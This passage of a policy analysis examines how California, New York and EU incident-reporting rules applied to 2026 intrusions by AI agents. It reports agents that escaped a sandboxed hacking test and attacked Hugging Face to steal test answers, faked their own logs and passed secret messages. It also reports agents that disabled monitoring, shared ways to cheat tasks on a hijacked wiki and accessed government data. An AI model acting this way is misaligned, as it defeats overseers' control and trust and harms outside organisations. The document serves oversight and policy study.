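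### Who else may see a report

Journalists and researchers cannot obtain the American reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, and New York exempts incident reports and summaries from its own public-records law. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish their assessments of internal-use risk. Legislators replaced that requirement with one to send confidential summaries to Cal OES, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

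A detailed public report on an agent's escape could show attackers which safeguards failed, and a company will describe its weaknesses more frankly if competitors can't read the report. But Arnold and Llerena point out that outside experts, including employees of rival laboratories, asked many of the best questions about the Hugging Face attack, which was possible only because the companies had published an account.

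From January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and legislature a public annual report that combines and anonymises information about the incidents it has reviewed. New York's first report is due a year later. Anonymity will be hard to maintain because there are so few companies. Readers would recognise the developer from one sentence about an agent attacking a website that hosts AI models, so Cal OES may have to be vague.

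Officials have more freedom to pass reports to each other, but in California that freedom does not clearly cover the internal-use summaries. SB 53 lets Cal OES or the Attorney General send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The clause does not mention the summaries, and another provision limits access to them to "personnel with a specific need to know the information". A lawyer could argue that a federal intelligence analyst has such a need, but the safer reading is that officials may not share the summaries under this clause.

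This is odd, because the summaries are where a developer would most likely mention that its models had started to automate its research, or had behaved deceptively without causing a reportable incident. As Arnold and Llerena argue, states often lack the resources and expertise for national security questions, and the federal government would be the one to act. New York allows its office to pass both incident reports and summaries to "other governmental entities". A company's summary could therefore reach the federal government through New York even if Cal OES did not share its copy.

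Foreign governments are not on California's list, though New York's wording may be broad enough to include them. In Europe, Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU with which they have confidentiality agreements. American officials could learn about an incident at an American company from the Commission, but they would first need to negotiate such an agreement.

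Under SB 53, developers could also meet California's incident reporting duty by following a future federal rule. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if it is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated rule then counts as complying with California's duty as long as it meets the federal one. If it breaks the federal rule, it also violates SB 53. Cal OES must cancel the designation if the rule no longer qualifies.

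The clause spares companies duplicate paperwork, but it could leave California without the reports, since the federal rule does not have to require a copy for the state. New York has a similar clause but requires developers to send the office a copy at the same time as they report to federal authorities. Neither state had an obvious rule to designate in 2026. The cyber reporting rule under CIRCIA would probably not qualify even when final, since it targets attacks on critical infrastructure in general rather than catastrophic risk from AI.

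### What silence costs

In California, a large developer that fails to report an incident, breaks its own safety framework or makes a false statement about catastrophic risk faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In both states the penalty depends on how serious the violation was. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also report critical safety incidents, but neither state's penalty applies to them.

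The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the provider breaks the AI Act's rules on such models, gives misleading answers to the Commission's questions or refuses to restrict a model. National law sets the penalty for failing to report under Article 73, which is not on the act's list of duties that carry the 3% maximum. The list does include the duty to have a quality-management system, which must cover incident reporting.

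These sums differ greatly for a big company. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the states' threshold for a large company, earns $1 million in about 18 hours. One with $10 billion earns it in under an hour. The European maximum equals 11 days of turnover for any company above €500 million, or €300 million for one with €10 billion.

The American fines are therefore too small to deter a large developer on their own. Repeated offenses could raise the total, because the cap applies to each violation. In the OpenAI case, California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. That is possible, since courts have counted violations generously under the Unfair Competition Law. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson,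 at $1,250 for each misleading communication about pelvic mesh.

Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up profits from its practices and change them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An order to test models differently could cost the company more than any fine.

These rules can discourage companies from reporting incidents. Neither state's act bars lawsuits over an incident that a company has reported, and California lets officials use the report to inform other agencies. An honest report may therefore help the Attorney General start a case worth far more than the $1 million the company risks by staying silent. But staying silent benefits the company only if nobody finds out, and its own staff usually know what happened.

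### Employees as a second source

SB 53 bars companies from retaliating against employees who tell the authorities that their employer has broken the act. For example, an engineer who knows that the company has hidden a critical safety incident can report it to the Attorney General. "Covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, may also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who raised the concern every month and inform the board every quarter.

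LawAI's analysis finds several gaps in the act's protections. The definition of who is covered is unclear and could include anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team. A danger that might kill 49 people is too small to qualify as a catastrophic risk. The act does not expressly protect someone who warns the public, even in extreme circumstances. It also does not protect contractors or outside evaluators, although developers often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Legislators removed contractors from the bill in the same round of amendments that cut the maximum penalty.

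In California, the fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, a hundredth of the maximum for hiding the incident. An employee who sues can win damages and court orders, and can shift the burden of proof to the employer. But few people would choose to spend years in court against their employer, however strong their case. New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's, covering contractors and protecting warnings about danger to even one person. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, also protects a whistleblower's relatives who work in the same field.

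Employees probably deter companies from hiding incidents more than the fines do, because a manager who hides one cannot know which colleague will talk. NPR reports that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. If a court agrees, the ruling would be evidence that a large developer considered its employees' silence important.

### Evidence for later laws

Arnold and Llerena argue that information is only as valuable as the action it leads to. If reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little benefit. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes an analyst for the trade group Chamber of Progress, who objected that the bill "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". OpenAI warned legislators that they might create another version of California's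 environmental review law, which began as a simple disclosure requirement and went on to delay construction for decades.

Supporters reply that SB 53 was never meant to let Cal OES control companies. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, describe it as a way to generate evidence. Ziosi and her co-authors explain that legislators might want evidence before giving the government more power, because regulating too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. The law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government checks their claims, an approach California's working group on frontier models called "trust but verify". Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* similarly defends the law by arguing that disclosure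 leaves room to experiment where rigid technical requirements would not.

This is a good reason to collect reports before deciding what to do with them. It is a weaker defence of the law as enacted, which relies much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. Legislators dropped the independent audits, the form collects almost nothing that an official could check, and Cal OES cannot compel a company to answer questions. Ziosi and her co-authors accept part of this criticism, writing that California will have to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

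The evidence will also be skewed towards events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident. If no company reported one in 2026, Cal OES's first annual report to the legislature will show a count of zero, even though the state alleges in a lawsuit that one company lost control of its agents more than 80 times.

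## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and what the laws required

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into outside organisations' computer systems without permission. By then, SB 53 had been in force for about half a year, and the EU's duty for general-purpose models for almost a year. These were the first widely known incidents to test either law's definitions and deadlines.

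### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case began with an internal test that OpenAI was running in July to measure how well its models could hack. The test used GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. The agents ran in an environment that should have had no route to the internet, but they got out and, from 11 to 13 July, attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local's summary of an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

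Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and stopped it. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July and said an autonomous AI agent had carried it out, but did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own test on 20 July, nine days after the attack began and a week after Hugging Face stopped it, and said so publicly on 21 July.

Nine days may be an underestimate. OpenAI acknowledged that it had noticed irregular activity as early as May, Mission Local reports. The outside investigators could not pursue this, because OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July and they agreed not to examine how well it had investigated the problem or responded to it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, called it an open question what OpenAI knew and when. The answer matters legally because each incident deadline starts with something the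 company knew. If engineers had seen agents escaping their test environment in May, that would have been a separate event with its own, much earlier deadline.

Some officials may have heard before the public did. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but the statement gives no date and names no authority. The latest a government could have learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible is therefore 21 July, when the public did.

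### Whether the attack was a critical safety incident in California

The attack injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so three of SB 53's four categories do not apply. Arnold and Llerena analyzed the fourth, deception, in July, within days of OpenAI's announcement. They thought the attack might meet each element individually but doubted it met all of them. More evidence has appeared since.

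One requirement is that the model used deceptive techniques against its own developer. Arnold and Llerena saw a case for this, because the agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide any of it, and they might simply have used every available means to finish the task. The August investigation fills much of this gap. According to Mission Local's summary, agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A false log misleads whoever reads it, so this requirement can now be assessed without working out what an agent intended.

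The deception must also have served to subvert controls or monitoring. Faked logs do this almost by definition.

The behaviour must have occurred "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The agents were in an evaluation, but it measured hacking skill on set tasks in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that anyone had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED therefore reads the exclusion too broadly when it concludes that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. A test that Anthropic ran in April comes closer to the exclusion. A researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back, which the model did. It then went beyond the request and built itself a route to the wider internet. The exclusion covers the breakout the researcher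 asked for much more clearly than it covers what the model did afterwards.

The remaining condition, that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest. Better hacking skills raise the possible consequences of an agent's actions, but so do most improvements in AI models. The damage at Hugging Face was limited and far short of 50 casualties.

There is also a reasonable argument that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the July attack. The law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the attack was a small example of both. OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. A lawyer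 for the company could answer that the attack revealed an existing risk without increasing it. But the statutory test is whether the incident *demonstrates* an increased risk, and an event can do that by revealing one. The question is close, and a cautious company would have reported the attack.

The state did not consider the July attack a close case. At a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, the Cal OES deputy director who heads its homeland security division, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later defended the limit to Mission Local, saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That reasoning is sound for ordinary break-ins, such as a thief copying an AI company's payroll, but it fits the July attack less well because an AI company's own models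 were the intruders.

Snow also spoke about two weeks before METR and Redwood published the evidence of faked logs. Cal OES has not publicly explained which element it found missing, so it is unclear whether that evidence would have changed its view. If the missing element was catastrophic risk, the evidence would make little difference.

If the attack had qualified, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to report it, 15 days after discovering its agents' role and two weeks after announcing it publicly. The announcement already contained more than the four items on the state's form.

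### What other rules would have required

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would very probably have covered the attack, because it did not yet contain the risk condition and the faked logs would have been enough.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 would not have added much even if they had been in force, because the shared definition would have raised the same doubt about catastrophic risk. But their lower standard of reasonable belief might have led to a report in a close case, and New York's new office does not have to interpret the definition as Cal OES does. If the attack had qualified, the report would have been due on 23 July, 72 hours after OpenAI traced it.

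State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He is probably right, because the agents did things no user had requested and OpenAI's technical controls failed critically. Either would have been enough under SB 1047 if the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm. The increase did not have to be material, as it does under SB 53.

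SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours from learning of an incident to report it, so if the bill had applied, the Attorney General would have had OpenAI's report by 23 July, two days after the public announcement. The state could have received a report weeks before the attack on Hugging Face if the irregular activity in May had also met the bill's definition of an incident. Whether it did depends on what OpenAI saw at the time.

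Some of Wiener's allies argue instead that SB 1047 would have made the attack less likely. Calvin argues that its mandatory audits would have given the state a basis for demanding better precautions. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by roughly two years. These claims are harder to check than Wiener's, since nobody knows whether an auditor would have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment. Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto the bill, said they did not regret it. Khanna thinks the federal government should do the regulating.

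In Europe the attack was more clearly reportable. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, so the code's five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applied. A first report was due at the AI Office by 25 July, counting from 20 July. The Commission could not yet have fined anyone for missing that date, because its enforcement powers began on 2 August.

The legal scholar Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. Some might be exempt because of how the act defines a provider. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market in July, but the other model was not. If only the unreleased model had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI could have argued that it was not yet that model's provider and so did not have to report the attack.

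Executive Order 14110 did not require developers to report incidents, but its requirement to report red-team results would have covered the test itself, with no fixed deadline. Under the quarterly rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, OpenAI would have emailed the Bureau of Industry and Security on 15 July, two days after the attack ended and five days before OpenAI knew whose agents were responsible. If the Bureau had sent its questions two weeks later, OpenAI's answers would have been due on 28 August. The answers would have come late, but they would have included the test results, the security measures and any activities that raised national security concerns, which is much more than California requests on its form.

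### The German website

On 4 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, and used it as a message board. The takeover reportedly happened in the spring, before the Hugging Face attack. The article, carried by NDTV as *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, drew on a study by independent researchers who had searched for signs of unauthorised agents and found them on the wiki.

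The activity lasted from 11 May to 2 July, according to Infobae's *Unión Europea examina un incidente grave de seguridad provocado por agentes autónomos* (2026). The researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents, which used the pages to store results and leave hints for later agents. The agents also shared ways to cheat on tasks and get round OpenAI's restrictions, and some tried to exploit security flaws in the site.

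Two people told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the site for weeks and kept quiet while they dealt with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack. Four people said that some investigators wanted to look more widely at such activity and that others in the company, including legal advisers, resisted. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation. It also said that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report on it. If the sources are right, this is an example of a long determination lag.

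On 7 September a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the website, according to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*. He did not disclose when it had arrived. Without that date and the date OpenAI linked the site to its own agents, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the five-day limit. If "weeks" means at least two, OpenAI knew by about 21 August and had to report by about 26 August, so a report sent after the article appeared on 4 September would have been late.

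OpenAI may not have been required to file a report. Editing a public wiki does little harm, although trying to exploit the site's flaws is closer to a security breach. The company may have filed as a precaution. The Commission had gained its enforcement powers a month earlier and, on 1 September, had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers.

The same uncertainty led to a different result in the "RubyGems" incident, which shares its name with a public repository of software packages. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, a spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal report. The headline's claim that OpenAI failed to follow the EU's rules remains unproven because, as the article notes, the act is not entirely clear about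 how severe an incident must be to require a report.

### Intrusions that took months to surface

The longest well-dated lag between an intrusion and notice to the affected government involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to reports, OpenAI's agents accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June, OpenAI discovered this some time in August, and it notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. California's lawsuit against OpenAI also includes the June incident, which it describes as access to non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The discovery and notice dates have less public support.

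OpenAI took between 44 and 74 of the 84 days to find out, depending on the date in August, and the remaining 10 to 40 days passed after it knew. It would have missed a five-day or 72-hour limit on the Australian notice, if one had applied, whichever August date is correct. It would have met a 15-day limit only if it found out on 26 August or later.

No American or European AI law entitled Australia to that notice. The European Commission might have passed a prompt report on to Australia, but only if the two had the necessary confidentiality agreement. The breach probably met the Code's description of a serious cybersecurity breach, though OpenAI could argue that a European duty does not cover an incident in Australia. California law required OpenAI to report the access only if the agents had also deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk.

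Anthropic's case has fewer public dates. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations, in incidents going back to April. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) mentions the same three. The earliest intrusion was between 91 and 120 days old when the public heard of it. It is not publicly known when Anthropic first noticed, or whether it told any government before the disclosure. If it discovered the intrusions only while checking its records after the Hugging Face incident, almost all of the delay was detection lag. If engineers had noticed in April, most of the delay came after detection. Meta disclosed similar behaviour by its models at about the same time, but there is no public date for when it first knew.

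OpenAI made two other disclosures about models that got around its own controls. On 20 July, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, it said it had paused another unreleased model that had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. In early October, according to the Associated Press's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.

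The October disclosure may fit SB 53's deception category better than the Hugging Face attack does. If the agents disabled monitoring during ordinary work, they subverted their developer's controls outside a test, and hiding an alert from the people who should see it is arguably deceptive. Catastrophic risk would again be the disputed element, but an agent that can disable its monitoring inside the company that builds it is close to what legislators had in mind. It is unclear from the public account whether the agents did this on their own initiative or OpenAI only found that they could. If OpenAI only found that they could, that was a test result, which no incident definition covers.

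### The dates side by side

The table shows when each report would have been due, assuming the event met the law's definition. That assumption is doubtful for SB 53 in every row. The 72-hour column applies to the RAISE Act and SB 1047, neither of which was in force. Executive Order 14110 does not appear because it set no deadline for incidents.

| Event | Company knew | A government knew | Due under SB 53 (15 days) | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under the EU Code (5 days) |
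|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack, 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July at the latest | 4 August | 23 July | 25 July |
| German website, 11 May–2 July | By about 21 August, if Reuters' sources are right | 7 September at the latest | About 5 September | About 24 August | About 26 August |
| Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | August | 10 September | 16 August to 15 September | 4 August to 3 September | 6 August to 5 September |
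| Anthropic's three intrusions, from April | 30 July at the latest | 30 July at the latest | 14 August at the latest | 2 August at the latest | 4 August at the latest |

In the Hugging Face row, every legal deadline falls after the public announcement. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it found out, sooner than any of these rules would have required, so a shorter deadline would have given officials no new information. In the other rows, the date the company learned of the intrusion is uncertain by weeks, and officials cannot enforce a three-day limit if they do not know when it began. The Australian row is the only one in which a stricter limit, honestly applied, would clearly have informed a government sooner. A 72-hour rule would have done so one to five weeks earlier, but OpenAI would not have found the intrusion any sooner.

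The meaning of the RAISE Act's wording is unsettled, so OpenAI could also have tried to delay its formal determination on Hugging Face until August and start the 72 hours then.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The complaint that Attorney General Rob Bonta filed in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November gives California's fullest account of OpenAI's agents. No court has ruled on its allegations.

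OpenAI allegedly admitted to the state more than 80 losses of control during testing. According to NPR, outside researchers had found fewer. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". The count is OpenAI's own and, as IBTimes UK points out, does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. It could include an agent that ran a forbidden command for a minute.

The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports a further claim of unauthorised access to foreign government databases that held sensitive health information, presumably a reference to the Australian case. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports the state's allegation that the company missed or ignored signs that agents were escaping before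 July while assuring the public of strict controls and constant oversight. If the state can prove this, it would also help establish what OpenAI knew and when.

Bonta's office thinks that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg", according to the Los Angeles Times.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. The Associated Press quotes him as saying that OpenAI had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since July. He listed detailed technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions. Earlier, when the subpoena arrived, he said the company had notified affected organisations and was still reviewing its models' activity.

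This defence has some merit. OpenAI let outside investigators in, within limits it set, and published material that no American law required. Anthropic and Meta also had intrusions, and a company that counts its losses of control will look worse than one that does not. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too. But according to NPR, OpenAI admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The public learned of the German website because outsiders found it.

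The complaint is also in tension with what Cal OES told legislators in August. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior" and that they endanger power grids and hospitals. Those allegations come close to describing the deception category, including the catastrophic risk. They do not strictly contradict Cal OES's position, because the lawsuit covers many incidents and rests on nuisance and consumer-protection law, while Cal OES was speaking about one event under SB 53. But if a court accepted the state's description, Cal OES would find it harder to maintain that nothing of the kind was reportable.

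### Whether anyone has reported under SB 53

As of mid-November 2026, there is no public record of a critical safety incident report under SB 53. This is only weak evidence that no developer has filed one, because the reports are confidential and Cal OES does not have to publish even an anonymised summary before January 2027.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. She added that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's thresholds for an incident report when the law passed. If she is right, zero incident reports could mean either that the companies had nothing reportable or that they concealed incidents.

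The evidence on SB 53's other duties is no clearer. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in September that OpenAI had failed to publish risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. The allegation concerns what a developer must publish when it releases a model. Such an assessment could have told officials about the danger before an incident revealed it, but the allegation does not show that OpenAI missed a deadline for an incident report.

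Two developments since then make reports more likely. OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend SB 53 to security breaches by models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. On 18 November, an expert panel convened by Newsom recommended wider incident reporting and a shorter deadline. Neither has changed the law so far, and Cal OES's reading of it in August suggests that another company whose agents repeated the Hugging Face attack would still not have to report it to California.

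## Whether notice arrives in time for a government to act

A report can help a government prevent harm only if it arrives early enough for the government to respond. The detection lag, the determination lag, the statutory period and the response time, which is how long a government needs to read the report, decide what to do and do it, must together be shorter than the time until the harm is done or the government loses the choice it wanted to make. For example, a ministry that wants stricter safeguards on a model before its release loses that choice on release day, even if nobody has been hurt.

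As an inequality:

detection lag + determination lag + statutory period + response time < time available

Of these, the AI laws set the statutory period and little else, although Article 73 also sets a seven-day limit for national authorities. The sum is a worst case because a company may report before its deadline. The sum excludes the determination lag if the clock starts at discovery.

Suppose thieves copy a model's weights and the developer notices two days later. The developer then takes all five days that the EU's Code of Practice allows for notifying officials, who need another three days to start investigating. The investigation therefore begins ten days after the theft. If the thieves need two weeks to get the model running without its safeguards, investigators have four days to find them. If the thieves need one week, the notice comes too late. With a 15-day deadline, the investigation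 would begin after 20 days, too late in both cases.

### An attack that lasted two and a half days

California's complaint against OpenAI says the Hugging Face attack lasted about two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK. If OpenAI had noticed its agents' first move and known at once that it was reportable, a 72-hour deadline starting then would have expired about 12 hours after the attack ended. A 24-hour deadline would have left officials about a day and a half to respond. But OpenAI took nine days to trace the attack to its own test, so a deadline that ran from when it knew would not have started until after the attack was over.

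Hugging Face stopped the attack itself. The AI laws do not require victims to report, and such a requirement would not have helped much here, since Hugging Face was better placed to act than any official. Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee that agents often work too fast and in too much volume for detailed human supervision, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). If a developer's own staff cannot follow its agents in real time, an official who relies on notice from the developer cannot either.

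To prevent an incident this fast, officials would need notice of something that happened earlier. If the irregular activity that OpenAI noticed in May was serious enough to report, notifying officials by the end of that month would have given them about six weeks to ask questions and perhaps insist on a more secure test environment before the attack.

Notice after the attack could still help other victims. An organisation that hears early can check its logs before it deletes them and replace any passwords the agents may have taken. Reuters reported on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's announcement, that OpenAI's agents had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal, according to Branch (2026) in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*. In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities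 and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

Officials can also help close the route the agents used. The Associated Press reports that they relied on stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, and other companies may run software with the same flaw. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to pass such information to companies at risk.

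Officials who know what went wrong can ask the developer what it has changed and when it intends to restart testing. They have until the company next runs a similar test, which may be weeks away. The 15-day limit in SB 53 is too long to help against the attack itself, but it could be short enough to prevent a second one if officials respond quickly.

### How far AI moves between reports

When a development is slow, officials have no attack to interrupt, but they need to know roughly what the models can do while they decide what to require. A report that meets the deadline may describe a model that the company has since replaced.

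One way to estimate how quickly a report goes out of date is to track METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are slower. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, estimated a doubling time of four to five months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), using the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives roughly four months.

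If growth is steady, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) over t days, where d is the doubling time in days. The table uses 122 days for four months.

| Interval | Where it applies | Growth at a four-month doubling | Growth at an 89-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Incident reports in New York and Illinois | 2% | 2% |
| 15 days | Incident reports in California | 9% | 12% |
| 90 days | Quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | 67% | 102% |
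| 365 days | A yearly schedule, if a developer in California chose one | About 8 times | About 17 times |

If the length of task that AI models can handle doubles every four months, a company whose best model can handle a 16-hour task would have one that can handle about 17 hours after 15 days and about 27 hours after three months. The choice between a 72-hour and a 15-day deadline therefore hardly affects how current a report is. A quarterly summary can miss most of a doubling, and a yearly one can miss three or four.

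For the strongest models, the table extrapolates a trend that METR can no longer measure well. METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and in March 2026 it estimated "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. It also published a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider it robust. The 89-day doubling time is probably too short, because a correction to METR's method in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Since 2019 the doubling time has been about 196 days, which would mean 5% growth in 15 days and 37% in a quarter.

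Progress inside a company also comes in steps. The company gets a better model when a training run ends, so a given fortnight may bring no progress or several months' worth. Task length is an imperfect measure of danger. A model that can handle tasks 9% longer may be no more dangerous than before, or it may now be able to complete an attack that it previously couldn't finish. The calculation is useful for comparing reporting intervals, but officials can't use it to work out when a model will become dangerous.

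### How officials learned of three developments in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview's cyber abilities changed federal policy. CIO Dive credits the model's debut in the spring with changing the administration's mind, and the executive order on early access followed shortly afterward, on 2 June. The administration also used export controls to slow Mythos and its successor, Fable, over security concerns, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Yet no incident law required Anthropic to tell any government what the model could do. SB 53 required it to publish a summary of its risk assessment once outside users had the model, and Anthropic chose that date. It may have briefed officials privately before then, but the American laws did not require it to.

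On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached "Critical", the top cyber level in its own safety framework. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, describes that level as the ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously, and says OpenAI paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security. OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model two days later.

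The August statement was voluntary, and it gave officials 27 days' warning before the release on 3 September. Under the law, the finding would have come out in the public risk summary, which was due at release and so would have given them no advance warning. The confidential summary of internal-use risk would perhaps have given more detail, but it would have been due on 30 September if the company reports by calendar quarter.

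Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra before release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, using access that developers grant voluntarily. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. British officials therefore had their own measurement to compare with the company's account.

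On 17 September Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading when it does the work itself under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so there is reason for some caution about the exact numbers. No law required the company to calculate or disclose them. If Anthropic had assessed whether this work could lead to a catastrophe, a summary of the assessment would have gone to Cal OES, but it would not have had to include the percentage.

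A quarterly report is too slow for this kind of change. If the share of the company's research led by its AI had grown at a steady rate from 1% in February, it would have been about 5% in a May report. By the next report, three months later, it was about 25%. Officials who had received only the May figure would have had little reason to hurry. The share cannot keep growing fivefold every three months, since it would pass 100% before the end of the year.

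In all three cases, the government's first public information came because a company decided to publish it. In two of them, the information came out earlier than the law would have required, so voluntary disclosure has worked better than one might expect, but it is hard to rely on. Arnold and Llerena point out that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay quiet. Without comparable figures from every developer, officials also cannot tell whether Anthropic is unusual or just the one that published. Branch objects more broadly that developers largely decide for themselves how to evaluate their models and what information reaches officials, and he thinks such voluntary practices cannot replace public rules.

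### How long governments took to respond

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July gave every government the same starting date, so the public record allows a rough measurement of response time.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the announcement | Government reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 31 July at the latest | 10 or fewer | A member of Congress raises the attack at a hearing |
| 10 August | 20 | First reported request for information, from House Democrats; Cal OES testifies to California's Assembly |
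| 24 August | 34 | First reported subpoena, from Alabama |
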